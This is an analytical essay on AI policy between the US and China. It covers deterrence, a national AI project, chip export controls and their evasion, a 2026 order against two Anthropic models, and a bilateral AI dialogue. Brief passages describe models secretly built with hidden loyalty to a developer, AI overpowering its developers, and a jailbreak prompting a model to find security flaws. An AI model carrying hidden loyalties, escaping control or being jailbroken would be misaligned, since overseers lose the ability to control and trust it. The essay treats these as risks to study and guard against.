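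*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI powers already deter one another, because each could sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other and survive. On this view, a new Manhattan Project would lead rivals to attack and end it, because a vast computing complex in the desert is easy to see from space and hard to defend. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that governments state which projects they would respond to and how, and build data centres away from cities.

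The nuclear comparison has an important weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power, based on what it believes a rival's AI developers are doing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objected that the trigger for a strike is too vague and may come too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that improve AI with little human involvement. That process could be well under way before a rival noticed, because satellite images of a data centre wouldn't reveal a better algorithm.

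Sabotage may also achieve little. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before. An AI developer that kept copies of its weights and code in several places might recover faster. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that such attacks would reliably work and warned that they could escalate.

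These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, but they do little to support Aschenbrenner's plan, because a rival that misjudged the situation could still attack. His security measures might even make such an attack more likely, since the better the Americans hid their progress, the less China would know about how much time it had left.

### Why winning might not help

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a "decisive strategic advantage", and assume that governments understand this and act rationally. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

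They argue that these assumptions, which make winning look essential, also make the race more dangerous in three ways. First, a rival that faces permanent defeat has a reason to go to war before the race ends. Second, a system that could overpower another superpower could also overpower its own developers if they lost control of it, and racing leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Third, even if they kept control, whoever commanded the system could overpower the winning country's own courts, legislature and voters.

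Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like both to hold back, and races only because it fears the other will race.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, winning while the other side holds back at 5, a race between both at 2, and being left behind at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two in seven, or about 29%. If it values winning at 9 instead, that chance has to be above two in three. If it values winning at more than 10, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

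Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about how much danger remains after a country wins the race to superintelligence. He believes that a two-year lead would give Americans time to make superintelligence safe and then offer China a deal, so he considers winning very valuable. They think the winner could easily lose control of the system or of its own government. But they still have to answer his point that countries could cheat on an agreement to limit AI. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that large training runs need, though this would be harder if better algorithms let a secret project use less of both.

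### Who would command it?

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied the danger that someone within the winning country could use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many people to cooperate, from soldiers to civil servants. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that need. A head of state might replace officials with systems that obey only him. A developer might secretly build loyalty to himself into models that the army later adopts. Or a small group might keep the best systems for hacking and planning to itself.

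Aschenbrenner uses the same risk to argue for government control. He notes that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the company's employees, because AI would have automated most of their jobs. He contrasts this with the checks on government that have lasted for centuries, including generals who refuse illegal orders. But his plan would weaken this last check, because AI could replace soldiers too, and a refusal by the generals would then matter much less.

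In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson say they think centralising development would probably be a mistake, mainly because the leaders of a single project might have much better AI than anyone outside it, including the people meant to oversee them. Several developers can keep each other in check, because none is likely to get far ahead and the government can buy from more than one.

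Forethought's researchers are far from certain of their case against a single project. They concede that a merger would stop Western developers from racing each other, though it might also make China race harder. A government could concentrate its security effort on one project, but so could foreign spies. Private companies can also be badly governed, and they lack the state's formal checks. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Forethought's researchers want audits for hidden loyalties and models that refuse to help with a coup. These measures would help, but in a classified project the public would have to trust that the audits were honest.

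### What happened to the atomic scientists?

The original Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, as a fenced town that appeared on no map. Two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, still passed information to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. The Soviets had to make the plutonium themselves, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only the computers to run it.

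Scientists had the most influence before the army took over. Leo Szilard drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. He also helped persuade Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. Aschenbrenner credits that decision with leading German physicists to pursue the wrong approach, though the German army also seems to have judged pure graphite too expensive.

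Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its effort, and he is the only scientist known to have quit for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The project continued even though the threat that had prompted it was gone. Kuiken, the commissioner, told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. If the United States assumes this, it is hard to see what news could end an AI race.

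In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and damage the prospects for international control. Efforts to establish such control did fail after the war. Days after the proposal, four senior scientists, including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August, and Truman almost certainly didn't see it before Hiroshima. The scientists themselves were divided. In a poll of 150 at Chicago, 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan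 followed by another chance to surrender, more than chose any other option.

Most people on the project had no chance to object. Groves wanted each worker to know only what the job required, so most of the more than 100,000 employees learned what they had been making from the news of Hiroshima. Situational Awareness warns against repeating the secrecy that kept the project from Congress and the vice-president. But Aschenbrenner's security plan calls for "rigid information siloing" and less freedom for researchers to leave, conditions much like those Rotblat worked under.

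After the war, scientists from the project campaigned openly against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. Oppenheimer became its leading scientific adviser and in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after a hearing that examined this advice as well as his past communist associations, the commission refused to restore his security clearance, which ended his access to secret information and his influence on policy. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022.

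AI researchers today are in a stronger position than the scientists of 1945 because they can join a competitor or speak in public. Their employers also already know how to build and sell the technology, so a government AI project would take over an existing industry rather than create one, as the government had to in 1942. Merging the companies would leave researchers with one employer and fewer outsiders to appeal to.

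The technical problem is also different. The scientists in Chicago mostly worried about what governments would do with a bomb that worked as designed, whereas AI researchers may need to warn that a system is not doing what its designers intended. Several teams might each see only some of the signs, and under Groves's rule they could not have told each other what they saw.

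## Do chip export controls make AI safer?

Amodei's entente and Aschenbrenner's project both require the United States to stay ahead of China, and export controls on chips are the main policy it has used to do that. People who defend the controls on safety grounds often merge the claim that they slow Chinese AI development with the claim that a longer American lead makes AI safer. The first could be true and the second false, for example if American companies used the extra time only to build more powerful systems.

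The government's stated reason for the controls is military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules, described their aim as restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

### Which chips, and who needs a licence

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on how much arithmetic it can do. Since October 2023 BIS has measured this by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for China. Some weaker chips that pack a lot of processing into little silicon also need one, because a buyer could otherwise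 get around the limit by connecting many of them.

In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China for months. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS then closed this gap by replacing the connection-speed test with a performance-density test, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

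A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of Nvidia's chips, but American law still applies to them because TSMC uses American equipment and software. Sellers also need a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are being shipped to another country. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

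### From a worldwide licence to H200 sales

The Biden administration published its broadest chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, put 18 allies in a favoured tier, and added a control on the weights of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was dropping the rule. BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026.

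President Trump then reopened part of the Chinese market, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts it roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which remained banned. In January BIS began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

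BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

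Beijing then became the main obstacle. Ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each but held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, but it stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

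### Smuggled and rented chips

C4ADS, an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, traced three smuggling routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Chinese universities buy chips through small local suppliers, traders send them through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and shell companies hide the real buyer. Reuters found an example of the first route in Chinese procurement records. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s from a local company. It also signed five contracts to rent computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*.

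Renting was easier than smuggling because it appeared to be legal. The rules restricted where a chip went and who owned it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to a data centre in Malaysia, as an investor explains in Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion of the diffusion rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the new Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and other Chinese firms.

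BIS acted on 19 November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power. Under the new rule, summarised in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent company. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers, though it would struggle to train one large model that way.

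The legal basis for the new rule is disputed. BIS now claims that it has prohibited these rentals since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that claim because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill in Congress that would give it the power to restrict such sales.

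### How much computing power have the controls cost China?

To judge whether chip export controls make AI safer, researchers need to know how much computing power China has and how much it would have had without the controls. They can only estimate the first, and they have to guess the second because it depends on purchases that never happened.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compiled a data set of about 500 AI supercomputers from public reports. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the data set covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and Chinese owners of banned chips have reasons not to disclose them. It is also unclear how much of the difference the controls caused, since American companies were spending far more on data centres anyway.

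Estimates of smuggling vary even more. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, working from public evidence, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. C4ADS documented university purchases and Asian shipments worth only about $22 million. It found more going through shell companies, but the large national totals still depend heavily on inference.

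In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year. As head of the agency that enforces the controls, he had a reason to give a low figure. Still, his agency later approved exports to China of more than four times that many American chips in six months. If Beijing had let them all in, Washington's licensing decisions would have changed China's computing power far more than a year of Huawei's output.

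There is good evidence that the controls have restricted China's supply of chips. Chinese firms pay smugglers for the best ones, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily buy them at home. The size of the effect is much less certain, and part of the shortage has been Beijing's own choice since it began blocking H200 chips.

### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

Amodei made his best-known case for the controls in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a much lower reported cost. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in his essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that the cost of a given level of AI capability was already falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model some months later fit the trend. Developers spend such savings on training more capable models, so they keep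 wanting more chips. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Amodei thought it had bought some of these before BIS banned them, that others were types that were still legal, and that the rest had probably been smuggled.

He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. People might smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but millions would be much harder to hide. If governments enforced the controls well, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might keep their lead by using it to build still better AI. If China had it too, it could devote more of its talent and industry to military uses and take a commanding lead.

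This argument is about who should hold power, and it would apply even if AI never malfunctioned. Amodei made the safety argument more directly in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to learn to inspect their models before building much more powerful ones. If the United States and China became able to build those more powerful models at the same time, he expected neither to slow down.

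A lead over China makes it easier for American AI companies to slow down, but competition among them may still deter them. The United States may be a year ahead of China while OpenAI is only weeks ahead of Anthropic. A company that paused could lose its customers to another American company before a Chinese one caught up. Using the lead to slow down would therefore take an agreement among American developers or a law that bound them all, and export controls provide neither.

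One drawback of the controls is that they probably made self-reliance in chips more urgent for China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that they were encouraging Chinese competitors. Huawei said in September that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and it continued to favour domestic chips when Washington offered it H200s. That response suggests that selling China more chips would not make it give up on self-reliance.

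Export controls could also make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on AI safety. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that same week and, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, promised greater cooperation on AI. Such a promise is easy to make, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to strain relations, but the curbs did not stop the two leaders from talking. The H200 sales may be a bigger problem for Amodei's argument, because Trump announced them as an agreement with Xi. If a president can trade chips for other concessions, developers can't count on a lead of any particular length.

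### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from accessing two Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, was available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 passes risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

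On 12 June Anthropic received a directive signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a BIS licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law already treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, and the directive treated use of a model similarly. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying this was necessary to ensure compliance.

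Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government cited "national security authorities" but did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. According to the company, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor security flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that the US government had helped to test the safeguards before release. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders have little to check its account against because the government gave it only verbal evidence.

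On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote to the company that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He said in a public post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted American organisations.

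Many safety advocates had wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, and the order showed that it could. That speed would have been valuable if Fable 5 had been helping users break into power stations. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

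Export law is poorly suited to making AI safer because it mainly controls who receives something. The directive barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using Fable 5, but its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the same jailbreak. A model that escaped human control would be dangerous whatever its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to determine users' nationality, which would mean collecting more personal information from everyone.

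Anthropic also had few ways to contest the order. BIS normally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts its decisions from the statute usually used to sue federal agencies. The administration and Anthropic were already in court over the military use of the company's models. Without a published standard for Fable 5, outsiders could not tell whether that dispute had influenced the order.

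OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". So for a few weeks two leading American developers held back, much as Amodei had hoped a lead would allow. But officials had not published a safety standard the models had to meet, so it is hard to say what the delay achieved.

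## Does protecting the nation crowd out protecting humanity?

People who defend export controls or a national AI project on safety grounds expect that protecting the United States will also protect everyone else. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto, saw evidence against this in history.

### Sears's ten cases

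In his dissertation, Nathan A. Sears examined why governments so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to the whole species. He writes in the abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that no world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They may agree on restraint if their leaders come to treat the danger as a threat to all humanity, which Sears calls humanity macrosecuritization. But if national securitization prevails, and leaders treat it as a matter of their own nation's security, they fear "the Other" more than the danger itself and put their own country's power first.

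In his account, which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power between states is, how much influence the people arguing for each description have at home, and what political leaders believe.

Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote "The Manhattan Trap" and posted "Against Aschenbrenner" under the name Deogin, lists ten cases from the dissertation. He counts four as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war). The other six are international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. Sears studied three of the ten in depth: atomic control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

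Sears judged these efforts by their results. An effort fails if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way to survive it, but states' response is not "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". A treaty that governments sign and ignore therefore counts as a failure.

One of the cases Sears counts as a success may fail the test. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew him, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also thinks Sears missed a good example of cooperation, the limits the superpowers accepted on missile defences.

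### Atomic energy in 1946 and the ozone layer in 1987

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". This is a very clear case of humanity macrosecuritization, or presenting a danger as a threat to all of humanity. But his plan also included punishments that no country could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working.

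Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs before settling the controls. In July the American military tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the UN never adopted it.

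Futerman puts much of the blame on this dispute over who would disarm first. The leaders' beliefs mattered too. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 journal article, builds on Sears's work. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes President Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control. Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defence policies around the bomb, and giving it up had become much harder.

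In 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in that layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They later turned the cut into a phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The Soviet Union joined after negotiators made an allowance for factories it was already building, and every UN member has since ratified the agreement.

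Washington and Moscow were rivals in both cases, but refrigerator gas was not a weapon, and the chemical companies could sell substitutes for it. The Reagan administration's economists also expected the benefits to Americans, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, to be far greater than the costs. An official who cared only about Americans therefore had good reason to sign the ozone treaty, whereas in 1946 such an official had at least an arguable reason to keep the bomb.

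This makes the ozone agreement weaker evidence for Sears than it first appears. Scientists warned of a danger to everyone, and that probably helped. But governments responded with production limits, trade rules and a fund after weighing costs against benefits, much as they do with other pollutants. It isn't clear that they needed to treat the problem as an emergency.

### Does the framing cause the failure?

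Sears had only ten cases, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they cover about six separate problems. One of his three detailed cases, AI, was still unfolding. He also set out to explain why states keep failing, and that makes it easier to find what the failures have in common than to check whether the successes had it too. It is also hard to measure which description "prevailed" except by looking at what governments did. If a historian infers from the American refusal to give up the bomb that the national description had won, the refusal can't also be independent evidence that this description causes failure.

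Rivalry between great powers might also cause both the national framing and the failure. Two governments that distrust each other will talk about national survival and refuse to disarm, and the talk may contribute little to the refusal. Sears partly accepted this, calling consensus or rivalry among the great powers the "central dynamic" and making the balance of power the first of his three conditions. Uchaev and Kvartalnov lean further in this direction in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), which connects the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change to an international system built around states. On that view, better language would not help much while the system stayed the same.

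Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the cases Sears counts as successes came during the Cold War. The amount of power each side had to give up varied more. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when its officials thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the existing nuclear powers kept their bombs while the other countries that joined agreed to go without. In both cases the great powers could protect humanity, at least on paper, without giving up much that they valued.

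So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Sears's. A national framing does the most damage when the dangerous thing is also a source of power, because any restraint then seems to help the enemy. When national and human interests align, the framing may do little harm. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a study of nuclear politics, Lewis-Jones (2025) notes that national security and humanity's security are often intertwined, and that a state which neglects humanity's survival undermines its own. Governments see AI as a source of power, which makes it much more like nuclear weapons than CFCs.

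Speaking for humanity is also dangerous, because somebody has to decide what humanity needs. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security*, their response to Sears, whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Sears had raised the same worry in a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, where he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between communities.

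### Futerman's warning and the problem of cheating

Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which mentions national security often and humanity rarely, repeats the pattern Sears found. He worries most about what happens after a government accepts that emphasis.

Aschenbrenner hopes the United States could use a lead in AI to spend time on safety. Futerman argues that officials would first have to stop treating AI as a matter of national survival, just when they had built a whole project on that belief. He also thinks a national race would destroy the trust that a joint international project needs.

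He argues that a treaty might even be easier to negotiate than in 1946, because superintelligence does not exist yet and nobody has to give it up. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. If the United States and China froze AI development today, the United States would still have the better models, and Chinese officials could object as Gromyko did.

In a comment below the essay, Stephen Clare objected that Futerman had written as if governments choose a story, when their incentives matter more. Clare wanted him to answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a treaty would be too easy to break. Futerman admitted that he had missed that passage and replied that a treaty's chances depend on what states want. If, as the theory of defensive realism holds, they care more about being safe than about dominating others, they might keep to an agreement that preserved the balance between them. He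 added that predicting a race can help cause one.

Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but he still wanted a comparison of the risks. He said that an attempt at cooperation that might collapse has its own dangers, including the spread of the technology and lasting authoritarian rule. Neither he nor Futerman offered an estimate. Much would depend on how soon inspectors noticed a secret training run.

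Futerman's essay also describes an option that doesn't depend on a treaty. Governments could handle AI through ordinary politics, as they handle most technologies, with technical standards, tests, legal duties and open debate about costs. He thinks they could even restrict the spread of model weights and improve cybersecurity this way. He adds that without a national emergency, perhaps no government would pay for a project as expensive as Aschenbrenner's, and powerful AI would take longer to arrive.

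That last prediction has held up poorly, since private investors have funded a great deal without any emergency. But Clare's objection is weaker against the option itself than against a treaty. A law that makes American developers test their models reduces accidents in America whether or not China passes one. It does much less about dangerous models built elsewhere, so some kind of agreement would still be useful. Futerman himself thought humanity macrosecuritization would probably be safer than ordinary politics in the long run, if it worked.

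### The US-China dialogue of 2026

In 2026 people inside the industry began asking governments for joint restraint. Employees of AI companies did so in a July letter. In September Amodei, who had wanted democracies to win a commanding lead, published an essay asking for international pacing of AI development. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, co-author of "Superintelligence Strategy" and by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes the essay alongside President Trump's speech days earlier at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements".

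His government had nonetheless agreed to talk to China. Trade officials from the two countries discussed AI in the days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, but both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, reprinted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The next exchange was due by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese one.

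Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech shortly before the leaders met again. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Safety advocates have wanted something close to this for years. Bessent also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

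Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement after the talks. Nobody has said publicly which actions count as major or how either country would check the other.

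The rest of the dialogue has moved slowly. The two sides had still not settled the details of the incident channel on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of AI experts by late November, so the promised exchange may have been the leaders' hour together, which also covered trade, Iran and farm exports.

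Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him in the CNBC interview calling them "two very different" matters. On the race he said, "We must stay ahead." Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference where he also said "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

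These remarks count against a strong reading of Sears, on which a national framing leaves no room for cooperation, but they fit the narrower claim well. Both countries can share a warning channel and keep racing. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up a hotline in 1963 while they went on building missiles, and it was still worth having. But Sears asked whether states had done enough to reduce the danger, and nothing agreed so far on AI limits what either country may build or when it must stop.

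After two months, it is too early to call the dialogue a failure. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A written definition of "major military actions" would be progress, as would a first meeting between the people who test models in each country. An agreement to delay a powerful model would be much harder to reach, because one country would have to give up an advantage.

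## Is there an AI race with China, and what does saying so do?

When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We must stay ahead" after the Shenzhen talks, he took for granted that the United States and China are racing toward the same thing. That assumes that Chinese developers are close behind American ones and that China's government wants the kind of AI American developers are trying to build. Both are factual claims, and they are separate from the question of what happens when officials and companies keep telling the public, and Beijing, that a race is under way.

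### How far behind are Chinese models?

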